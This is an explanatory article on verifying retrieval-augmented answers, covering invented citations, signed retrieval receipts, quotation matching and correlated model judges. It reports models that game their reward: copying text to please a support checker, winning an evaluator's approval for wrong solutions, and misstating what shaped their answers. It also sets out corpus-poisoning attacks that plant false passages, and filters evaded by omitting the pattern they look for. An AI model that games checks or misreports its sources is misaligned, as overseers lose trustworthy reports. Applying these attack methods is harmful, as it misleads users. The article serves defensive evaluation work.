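# Checks on retrieval-augmented answers that the language model cannot fabricate

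## How retrieval-augmented answers go wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Without retrieval, a model answers from what it learned in training, which stops at some date, and the reader has no sources to check. Fetching documents for each question eases both problems. Search engines that show a written answer above their results use RAG, as do many assistants that companies run on their internal documents.

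The model that writes an answer often writes its citations too, so the citations are weak evidence that the answer is right. Builders and auditors of these systems therefore look for checks whose results the model cannot fabricate, such as a record that the system fetched the cited page, or agreement among unrelated sources. How useful a check is depends on what went wrong.

### From question to cited answer

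Take a question about an invented bridge: in what year did the Arlen Bridge open? The true answer is 1931.

Before anyone asks a question, an operator assembles a corpus, the collection of documents from which the system will retrieve. The corpus might be Wikipedia, a news archive, a company's own wiki or the open web. Software cuts the documents into passages. For one of their tests in *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) cut English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. An embedding model then turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The vectors are stored in an index. All of this happens offline, as Sunil, V and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*.

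When the question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too and scores each passage *T* against the question *Q*:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim measures how close the two vectors are, commonly by their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. Older retrievers score a passage by the words it shares with the question, without using vectors, and give rare words more weight. Both kinds keep the *k* passages with the highest scores, called the "top k", and *k* is five in most of the experiments below. The score does not measure truth, so a passage that dates the Arlen Bridge to 1947 can score as high as one that dates it to 1931.

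The system then puts the question and the top-k passages into one prompt, from which the generator, a language model, writes the answer. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) writes the whole process as *a* = *G*(*q*, *R_k*(*q*, *K*)), where the generator *G* produces the answer *a* from the question *q* and the *k* passages that the retriever *R* picks from the corpus *K*. The operator controls *G* and *R*, but much of *K* may come from strangers.

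The last step is adding citations. In some systems, ordinary software attaches them from the retrieval record, while in others the generator writes them word by word, like the rest of the answer.

### Invention, error and planting

A language model that writes its own citations can invent them, even when it has web search. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to open the web addresses that ten commercial models and research agents, all with web search, had cited in answer to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% failed to open, depending on the model. They looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they attributed the failure to link rot; if not, they counted the address as invented. By this measure, 3% to 13%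 of the cited addresses had probably never existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in "deep research" mode had the highest rate, 13.3%. For four OpenAI search models, the archive had no copy of any failed address, which suggests that the models made those addresses up rather than copying them from search results. The archive is incomplete, so some addresses counted as invented probably belonged to real but obscure pages, and the models tested are from 2024 and 2025.

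A second kind of failure occurs when the generator correctly reports a passage that is itself wrong, for example because somebody mistyped a year, a figure went out of date, or one site copied another's mistake. Such errors are plausible and unintentional. It is hard to say how often they alone make an answer wrong. Before any attack, the system that Zou and colleagues built answered 70% of its questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO, three standard sets of test questions that each come with a corpus of millions of passages. But the wrong answers could equally have come from a retriever that missed the right page or a generator that misread it.

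Retrieval often seems to return few passages that support the correct answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions queries, using a language model to judge relevance. For most queries, fewer than three of the five were relevant to the correct answer. One bad passage is therefore offset by fewer good ones than the size of the corpus suggests.

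The third failure is a poisoned passage, one that an attacker has written or altered to change an answer. The reader sees the same result as in the other two failures, a fluent sentence with a reference beside it, but the remedies differ. A log of what the retriever returned exposes an invented passage but not a poisoned one, because the retriever did return the poisoned passage.

### What the attacker can and cannot reach

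The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes "resource control", the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will read at run time, from "model control", the ability to modify the model's parameters. Corpus poisoning requires only resource control. An attacker might edit a public wiki page, publish a website that a crawler will collect, or work inside the company whose documents the system indexes. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents are open to malicious editing.

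In the black-box setting that most of these studies use, the attacker cannot see the retriever's or the generator's parameters and cannot alter the user's question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also rules out deleting or changing the honest documents, so the attack has to succeed despite any true passages already in the corpus.

Zou and colleagues identify two conditions that a planted passage must meet to produce the attacker's answer. The retrieval condition is that the retriever places the passage in the top k, and the generation condition is that the passage then causes the generator to give that answer. The first exploits the design's assumption that closeness to the question is a sign of usefulness, and the second exploits the assumption that whatever the retriever returns is evidence.

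An attack that meets only one of the two conditions rarely succeeds. On Natural Questions, planted texts that matched the question but made no claim took every place in the top five, yet the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts optimised only to force an answer never reached the generator, and the attacker's answer appeared 2% of the time. False stories written without special attention to retrieval took about half the places and succeeded on 69% of questions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, found the same gap between retrieving a planted text and using it in systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities. At least one planted fact reached the generator in over 90% of the attacked questions, but the answers did not always use it. They suggest that the model's own knowledge sometimes filtered it out.

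### Five texts, then one

*PoisonedRAG* is the usual starting point for work on these attacks. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three test sets and assigned each question a wrong target answer. They planted five texts per question in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. When Google's PaLM 2 was the generator and the attacker had no access to the retriever, the system gave the target answer on 97% of the Natural Questions items, 99% of HotpotQA and 91% of MS-MARCO. Seven other models gave broadly similar results. Knowing the retriever's parameters added little, and with PaLM 2 on Natural Questions the rate stayed at 97%.

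The attacker's five texts are a tiny share of a database of millions, but the generator receives only the five passages that the retriever returns. On Natural Questions, about 96% of those passages were the attacker's. When Zou and colleagues had the retriever return more than five, the results included more passages from other sources, and the attack succeeded less often. *PoisonedRAG* thus breaks the honest-majority assumption, which is that most of the retrieved passages are outside the attacker's control.

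Zhang and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs that majority. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants a single text per question. Across the same three test sets and four OpenAI models, it succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, compared with 52% to 83% for the black-box version of *PoisonedRAG* when limited to one text. Raising the number of retrieved passages from five to 30 made little difference. CorruptRAG exploits language models' tendency to trust information that appears more recent, so one planted passage can outweigh several legitimate ones. The attacker must know the correct answer, but Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone can get it by asking the system the question beforehand.

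One planted text is sometimes enough for an attack to succeed, but the exact success rates are less certain and depend heavily on the model. When Lu and colleagues retested both attacks with one text each, *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 22% to 46% of questions and the two variants of CorruptRAG on 28% to 77%. The retest used small generators, with four to eight billion parameters, and tiny corpora, one with little more than a hundred unpoisoned passages. It therefore doesn't overturn the earlier figures, but it does show how much they vary with the set-up. Zhurekbay and colleagues tried five single-text attacks on eight models and found that none was strongest in every case.

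### Counting successes

All these figures are attack success rates. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer:

attack success rate = targeted questions answered with the target answer ÷ all targeted questions

Studies differ on what counts as giving the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the output. By that rule, "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931, not in 1947 as some pages have it" counts as a success for an attacker whose target answer was 1947. They also read the answers themselves and found similar success rates. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the rate was 97% by the rule and 92% by human reading. Lu and colleagues have a language model judge whether the answer adopts the false claim, and they exclude questions that the system already answered with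 that claim before the attack.

A system that refuses every question also gets a perfect score of zero on this rate. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, report defences that block some attacks but introduce the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared before. This is one reason to read a low rate alongside the system's accuracy on the same questions.

A low attack success rate also means little if the attacker was not trying to get past the defence in place. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built such attacks against 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against the majority. Those defences guarded against jailbreaks and hidden instructions rather than poisoned corpora, but the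 same reasoning applies. Adaptive attacks can also be simple. The attacker in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) knew only which surface pattern a filter looked for, and left that pattern out.

### False claims and hidden orders

A poisoned passage, in the sense used here, contains a false statement of fact but no instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document in the hope that the model will follow it. The boundary between the two is not settled. NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG system's corpus as indirect prompt injection because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker can use the data to interfere with the instructions.

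The narrower distinction is more useful for choosing a defence, as results from Zhang and colleagues show. They tested a language-model detector, built to catch injected instructions, on both kinds of text. It caught 95% of the planted instructions and cut that attack's success rate to 6%. It caught only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, and that attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The detector looks for commands, so it is not designed to catch false claims such as a wrong date.

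### Four cases of the Arlen Bridge

The question about the bridge can go wrong in four ways that call for different evidence. In each the bridge opened in 1931.

1. The generator cites a passage that does not exist. Whatever year it gives, the retriever returned no such text and there is nothing behind the reference.
2. Four websites give 1947, all of them copying one mistaken entry, while two separate archives give 1931. Nobody has attacked anything. A simple count of pages favours the wrong year by four to two.
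3. The retriever returns ten passages. An attacker planted three of them, which give 1947, and the seven honest ones give 1931. A count favours the right year, but a generator that reads all ten together may not count.
4. The only pages on the question are the attacker's. The subject is a data void, a question on which few or no reliable pages exist. The cited pages are real and they agree on 1947, because the corpus holds no honest page to contradict them.

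## What it means that the generator cannot fabricate a signal

A signal is a measurable result that counts as evidence for or against an answer. Suppose the generator writes that the Arlen Bridge opened in 1931, gives a confidence of 95%, and cites a county archive. The claim, the confidence and the citation all come from the same model. If a program then finds the archive page among the stored passages and compares it with the claim, the result is a different kind of evidence, because the generator cannot write it.

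### The test

The generator cannot fabricate a signal if something else computes it and the result depends on at least one input that the generator cannot write. The second condition requires that a different value of that input could turn a pass into a fail. A program that loads the stored passage and then approves every citation does not meet the second condition.

| Signal | Who computes it | From what | What the generator can write |
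|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The generator | Question and passages | The result |
| Its own account of its sources | The generator | Question and passages | The result |
| Agreement among its repeated answers | Outside software | The answers | Every input |
| Support for a claim in the cited passage | A separate checker | Claim, citation, stored passage | The claim and the citation |
| Signed record of retrieval | The system's software, before the answer | Returned passages and a secret key | Nothing |
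| Entry in a curated knowledge graph | Curators, before the question | Their sources | Nothing |

### Signals that the generator writes

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four small open models for an answer and a percentage. They measured calibration error by sorting the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each band's confidence and its share of correct answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. These models averaged between 0.41 and 0.58 across four test sets. In a further experiment on two of the models, they put two passages supporting a wrong answer beside the correct passage. Calibration got worse, but average confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, so a reader could not have detected the conflict from the percentage.

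Larger models are also poor at reporting what shaped their answers. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions together with a user's suggested answer, and asked each model what it had relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in four tries without it. Nine of the eleven models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited the user in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. The models' accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing scores 0.50.

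Training can improve these statements. Zhou and colleagues raised the scores of four open models to between 0.85 and 0.90 on the same measure. But the generator still writes the statements, and the researchers advise pairing them with an outside audit in high-stakes settings, such as rerunning the model without each piece of information.

Agreement among repeated answers is easier to mistake for an outside check, because ordinary software can compare them, but the generator produces every answer being compared. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 further answers to each question and separated errors that changed between answers from those that recurred every time. They tested a detector that measures how much the answers differ in meaning, scoring it by the chance that it ranks a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on varying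 errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors, which is roughly chance or worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so the errors this detector misses may become a larger share of the total as models improve.

Asking the model to reconsider its answer is not much better. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models that saw their own earlier answer and no new evidence repeated it in 84% to 95% of the cases where they committed to an answer.

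### Signals computed or fixed outside it

A support checker estimates whether the generator's sentence follows from the stored text of the passage it cites. The generator controls the sentence and the citation but not the passage. Simpler checks also compare the generator's output with data it does not control. *Deterministic, Model-Independent Grounding-Integrity Mechanisms for Retrieval-Augmented and Agentic Language-Model Systems* (Wenzel, 2026) describes software that tests every citation against a registry of evidence. If a citation matches no entry, the software sends the answer back, and removes the citation if the fault persists.

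It matters that software, not the generator, acts on the result. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge a proposed answer and, in separate trials, to solve the same problem with that answer shown. On one family of logic problems, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had correctly judged invalid. Passing a checker's verdict back to the generator as advice may therefore achieve little.

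Some signals exist before the generator writes anything, such as a signed receipt for a retrieval, whose signing key stays outside the model, or an entry in a curated graph that dates the Arlen Bridge to 1931. The generator can contradict these records but cannot alter them. However, software still has to match the generator's sentences to the records, and the result can depend on the wording. For example, it may not match "opened in 1931" and "welcomed its first traffic in the early thirties" to the same entry.

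Many real systems mix these kinds of signal. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that compares a model's claims with signed records of the tools it ran, but also asks the model to label each claim as an observation or an inference. The system caught 94% of invented tool calls, which it can detect from the records alone, and 82% of inferences presented as facts, for which it relies partly on the model's labels. Basu notes that a model trained to mislabel its claims could get past the part of the check that uses those labels.

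### What the generator can still influence

The generator can choose which passages to cite. In the third Arlen case, most of the passages give 1931, but a generator that writes 1947 and cites a planted passage will pass a check of that citation, because the passage is real and supports that year. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studies this behaviour with two contradictory documents, separating answers that disclose the conflict from answers that silently take a side. Checking the answer against all the retrieved passages, not just the cited one, removes much of this freedom, but only if the checker reports the conflicts it finds. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) finds that language-model judges too rarely use the verdicts meant for mixed evidence, even when their instructions define those verdicts. If the model also writes the search queries, it can influence which passages are retrieved.

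The generator also controls the wording of its answer. Many checkers split an answer into small claims and report the share that the evidence supports. *Core* (2024) showed that adding uninformative or repetitive claims could raise this share enough for corrupted biographies to outscore clean ones. For example, "The Arlen Bridge is a bridge" counts as a supported claim, and repeating it adds another. This requires no intent, because a model that happens to write in a vague or repetitive style gets the same benefit.

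Training can turn such accidents into habits. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models with a support checker's verdict as the reward: the share of an answer's sentences that the checker found supported. A sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to pass. Let ρ be the share of copied sentences in an answer, s_c the rate at which copied sentences pass, and s_a the rate for sentences that the model writes itself. The reward is then

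R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

and since s_c is larger than s_a, the model can raise R by copying more, without making its own sentences any more reliable. The training did what the formula predicts. For one model with nine billion parameters, the reward rose from 87 to 99 out of 100, while the share of copied text went from 39% to 73% and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The answers also became less useful: the score for containing the expected short answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

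The obvious fixes for copying caused other problems. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of questions, and two thirds of its sentences were so empty that the checker could accept them from the question alone. A penalty for drifting from the original model held copying steady but more than doubled refusals. The fix that worked scored each sentence separately and gave credit only to those that the model had written itself, that added something to the question and that the passages supported. Throughout, the generator learned which sentences the checker would accept, but it never forged a verdict.

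How far a model learns to exploit a checker depends on the checker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training against a weak checker, which agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements, and a strong one, which agreed on 92%. The model trained against the weak checker gained reward that the panel did not credit, while under the strong one its reward and the panel's score rose together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained for long enough learned to get a "yes" from its evaluator for wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Including known correct answers for 1% to 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

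*Wrong the Same Way* (2026), however, reviews results in which checker errors of up to 20% barely affected training, and others in which systematic errors stalled or wrecked it. Copying appears to cause systematic errors, since it raises the score every time. The same caution applies to reward models that score a generator's use of evidence.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

The most convenient checker is another language model. It meets the test above because the generator cannot write the checker's verdict. But if both models misread a passage in the same way, the checker will approve the mistake. Adding more checkers will help only if their errors differ.

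Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much they differ. Nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what a support checker does. Kohli used 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people, and treated the majority label as correct. For each pair of judges, Kohli then computed the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes give no information about the other's and 1 if they always err on the same items. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

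n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At this correlation, adding judges cannot raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Its majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The items deliberately included many on which people disagree, but that does not fully explain the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same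 label.

Newer models still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same one. Errors of frontier and small open models correlated at only 0.07, and adding five open judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three frontier judges alone had a more accurate majority than the mixed panel, 93.3% against 91.5%, so greater independence helps little if the judges who provide it are often wrong.

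Tan and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result, that errors one model repeats rarely recur in another. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model consistently got wrong. Their criterion is stricter, since the second model had to give the same wrong answer every time, and that model was also much larger. An open trivia question also allows many more wrong answers than a choice between two or three labels. A second model therefore seems more useful for catching invented facts than for catching misread passages, though neither study compared the two directly.

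Documents can also contain the generator's mistakes. Kawada and Kellis found that models more readily adopt a wrong answer from outside if they already tend to produce it. The generator is therefore more likely to adopt a false claim from a passage if the claim is a common misconception, and this happens before any checker runs.

### What a pass is worth

The worth of a signal can be expressed as a ratio:

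P(pass | answer true) / P(pass | answer false)

A check's likelihood ratio is how many times more often true answers pass than false ones. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that an answer is true by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. Suppose 80% of a system's answers are true (odds of 4 to 1), and a check passes 95% of true answers and 20% of false ones. The ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, so a pass raises the odds to 4 × 4.75 = 19 to 1, or 95%. A fail multiplies the original odds by 0.05/0.80, which lowers them to 1 to 4, or 20%.

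A high pass rate alone does not show that the claims are supported. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that for 12 of 14 models, over 94% of cited links worked, while the claims attached to them could lack support nearly half the time. If half the claims are unsupported and 94% of all links work, then at least 88% of the links on unsupported claims work. A link is then at most 1/0.88, or 1.14, times as likely to work when the page supports the claim as when it does not, so a working link is weak evidence of support.

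Basu's results let us compare a signal from outside the generator with one from within it. The receipt system, which is outside, passed 96% of clean responses and 9% of those with an inserted error, so a clean response was about 10.7 times as likely to pass. Asking the model twice and flagging differences passed 88% and 55%, a ratio of 1.6. If a response has an 80% chance of being clean before the check, a pass raises that to 98% with receipts and 86% with asking twice. The gap probably overstates the advantage of receipts, because Basu built the test from the kinds of errors that the system was designed to catch. "Clean" here also means faithful to what the tools returned, which may itself be wrong.

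Ratios from several checks multiply only if the checks err independently. Two independent checks, each with a ratio of 4.75, would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 80% to 98.9%. If the second check always repeats the first, the probability stays at the 95% reached after the first check. The correlations that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured put panels of language models between these two cases.

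### When an attacker supplies the false answers

The 20% in the example applies to ordinary false answers, such as those caused by misreading. An attacker can cause a different kind by planting a passage that states plainly that the Arlen Bridge opened in 1947. If the generator repeats this and cites the passage, a support checker should pass the claim as it would a true one. If false answers of this kind pass 95% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the probability that the answer is true remains 80% after a pass.

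Even that is generous, because it assumes that the attack doesn't change the probability that an answer is true before the check. On the questions that *PoisonedRAG* targeted, the system gave the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time, so that probability was below 10%. A ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. An operator who measures the check on everyday traffic will not notice the problem, because a handful of targeted questions barely changes the average.

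The generator fabricated nothing in this example. Basu makes the same distinction for receipts. If a tool returns false data, the receipt is still valid. Conversely, an attacker who can only plant documents cannot change the answer a model gives without documents, but the generator writes that whole answer and could fabricate it. A check can therefore be one that the generator cannot fabricate but an attacker can, or the reverse.

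## Proof that the cited passage was retrieved

A cited page may not exist, or the system may never have fetched it. These are the narrowest citation failures to check for, and ordinary software can detect most of them without interpreting the text.

### Citations that lead nowhere

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar (*Columbia Journalism Review*, March 2025), reports a test of eight AI search tools that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran in February 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and chose an excerpt from each article that, when pasted into Google, returned the original within the first three results. They gave every excerpt to every tool, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the answers were wrong.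 The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3.

Many of the links were broken too. In 154 of Grok 3's 200 responses and more than half of Gemini's, a cited address led to an error page. Grok 3 often gave a made-up address even for an article it had identified correctly. The tools' responses rarely included a warning that they might be wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. Each tool was given each excerpt only once, and few people use search tools this way, so the percentages may not apply to everyday questions.

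Rao and colleagues provide the closest later measurement. Besides the ten systems described earlier, they tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of about 168,000 cited addresses, 8.2% failed to open. Citing more addresses did not lower the failure rate, since GPT-5.1 cited 46 per question and 8.5% failed, while Gemini cited 11 and 4.2% failed.

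Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool for testing addresses, the share of confirmed dead links in the final answers fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction.

But a working link does not show that the system read the page. In a small pilot, *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) found 20 "relayed" citations, in which the system credited a source it had never retrieved and took all or part of the claim from another page that mentioned that source. Suppose a travel blog says that the Arlen Bridge opened in 1947 "according to the county archive". A system that reads only the blog may cite the archive's page, which exists but gives the year as 1931.

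Sometimes the system does not search at all. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture and was told it had not happened. Two days later the Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) attributes such failures to the automated routing that determines when to search, which the companies do not explain publicly.

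Outsiders often cannot check what a system fetched. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measures how often research agents open the pages they cite. This was possible with OpenAI's interface, which records searches and page openings, but not with Google's Gemini Deep Research, which returns only the finished report and its links. A system's operator, however, has the full record and can compare every citation with it.

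### Identifiers and registries

The simplest comparison uses identifiers. The software gives each retrieved passage an identifier, stores that identifier in a registry and shows it to the generator beside the text. The generator then cites identifiers instead of writing out titles or addresses. The answer passes if *C*, the set of identifiers it cites, is a subset of *E*, the set of identifiers retrieved for this question.

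*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes a strict version of this check. The software first reduces each source to a standard identifier, such as a book's ISBN, so that two forms of one address do not count as two sources. It matches the draft's citations to these identifiers and rejects any that are not in the session's evidence. It then lists each claim beside the text offered to support it. If a check fails, the system either goes back one stage, which it can do only once, or declines to answer. Citations are checked against the session's evidence because a registry of the whole corpus would also accept passages that the system did not retrieve for this question.

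Because the lookup is exact, it catches every identifier that is not in the registry, and it takes almost no compute. However, it misses real identifiers used in the wrong place. If the passages are numbered 1 to 5, a generator that writes 3 instead of 2 will pass. Long random identifiers make it very unlikely that an invented one will match, and in *CITECHOICE* (2026) a GPT-5.4 agent cites through opaque handles of this sort. But its answers contained a median of 29 citation markers spread over six documents, which gives it many opportunities to attach a real handle to the wrong sentence.

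Citation numbers can also conflict in systems with several agents. In the research system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, each research agent numbers its own references, and a separate registry numbers all the addresses the agents verified, so "[4]" can refer to different pages in different places. Wenzel proposes a single registry that all the tools share and that stays the same when the system revises an answer. It also marks whether each entry is a primary source or derived from something else, such as an earlier conversation.

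### Quotations matched to stored text

A stricter system requires the generator to quote the passage as well as identify it. Software then searches the stored text for the quotation. This catches invented quotations attached to real identifiers.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well 14 language models quote retrieved text. They built a system on four clinical guidelines about heart disease and diabetes, and had a model write 222 questions answerable from the guidelines. Every model received the same retrieved sections, so differences in retrieval could not affect the comparison. The models were instructed to follow each clinical claim with a section identifier and a short passage copied word for word from that section. The matching software accepted exact copies, copies that differed only in capitalization or minor symbols, and copies with an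 ellipsis in the middle.

The researchers measured the density of the citations, the accuracy of the quotations and whether the quotations were sufficient. For the last of these, a language model judged whether the matching quotations supported every point of the claim. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases. Results for seven of the models show how far the measures can diverge:

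| Model | Claims with a citation | Quotations that match | Claims fully supported by matching quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 99.1% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 69.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 66.2% | 13.2% |

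The stronger models can copy text accurately, and their most common error was quoting too little. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation covered only the dose and the purpose. When the researchers had a model search the retrieved sections for the missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%, so most of the unsupported details were in the text the model had read. The test was favourable because every question had an answer in the guidelines.

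Software can go further and force quotations to match. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) does this by restricting the generator, while it is writing a quotation, to words that continue a passage in the source. Every quotation is then verbatim, so matches can't be used to judge how accurately the generator would quote on its own. Software can also let the generator write freely and then replace its near-copies with the closest source text. This also produces a perfect match rate, but it hides errors that an auditor might want to count.

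A quotation can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the stored page reads: "The guidebook's statement that the Arlen Bridge opened in 1947 is a misprint for 1931." The quotation "the Arlen Bridge opened in 1947" matches it exactly. An ellipsis can also mislead, as when "The bridge opened in 1931, closed after a flood and reopened in 1947" becomes "The bridge opened … in 1947". A matcher that allows ellipses will accept this, although few of the quotations in the clinical study relied on one. Showing the reader the surrounding sentences helps. Quotations also need a minimum length, since a phrase as short as "in 1931" appears on many pages.

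The software also needs to search for the quotation in the passages retrieved for this question, not just anywhere in the corpus. A model may have memorised a public guideline in training and be able to quote it without retrieving anything. Such a quotation could still match the corpus, but only a match in the retrieved passages shows that the generator received those words as input.

### Receipts from the software that runs the tools

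Registries and quotation checks assume that the record of what the system retrieved is accurate. A signed receipt protects that record. In the system that Basu describes, the generator can request a search but cannot run one. Separate software, the runtime, runs the search, writes a receipt and passes the results to the generator with the receipt's identifier. The receipt has these fields:

| Field | Contents | What it helps to expose |
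|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique label for this call | A reference to a call that never took place |
| Tool name | The tool that ran | A result credited to the wrong tool |
| Input hash | A fingerprint of the query | A different query |
| Output hash | A fingerprint of the raw results | A later change to the stored results |
| Result count | The number of results | A wrong count, or a claim that nothing was found |
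| Facts | Names, dates and figures that fixed rules extract from the results | A misreported value |
| Time and duration | When the call ran and for how long | An old result presented as new |
| Signature | A value computed from other fields and a secret key | A forged or altered receipt |

The fingerprints come from SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 256-bit number. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The signature uses a version of the function that also takes a secret key:

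signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

Computing the signature requires the key, whereas any program, including one that the generator writes, can compute an ordinary SHA-256 fingerprint. Seeing other valid signatures, however many, does not help in computing a new one. A generator without the key can only guess, with one chance in 2^256 of being right.

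Basu's printed formula leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. An intruder who could edit stored receipts could therefore change a count from three to five and leave the signature valid. Recomputing the count from the raw results would expose the change, because the signature covers their fingerprint, but signing every field would be simpler.

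Checking receipts added about 12 milliseconds per response in Basu's tests. The system caught 91% of false claims that a search had found nothing and 88% of wrong counts. Its lowest rate was 78%, for citations to web addresses the agent never fetched, which is the failure that matters most here. Basu attributes this to the need to fetch the page again, which can fail if a site blocks the request or has changed. Refetching is a fallback for agents whose tool calls the runtime does not control. It takes 200 to 500 milliseconds and gives weaker evidence, because it shows that the page exists now, not that the agent read it earlier.

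The key must also be out of reach of any program that the generator can run. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) keeps it in a separate process between the agent and its tools. The process signs each call and adds it to a log in which every entry affects a single combined fingerprint, so edits to old entries can be detected. In tests on 200 receipts, the software accepted all the genuine ones and rejected all the altered ones. An operator can let outsiders check receipts because the software verifies them with a public key, which cannot create signatures, whereas with Basu's method anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one.

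Matching prose to receipts is much less exact than checking signatures. Maxwell's software also reads the agent's reply and flags claimed actions that no receipt supports. On 60 live examples, it caught 25 of the 26 unsupported replies but wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 supported ones.

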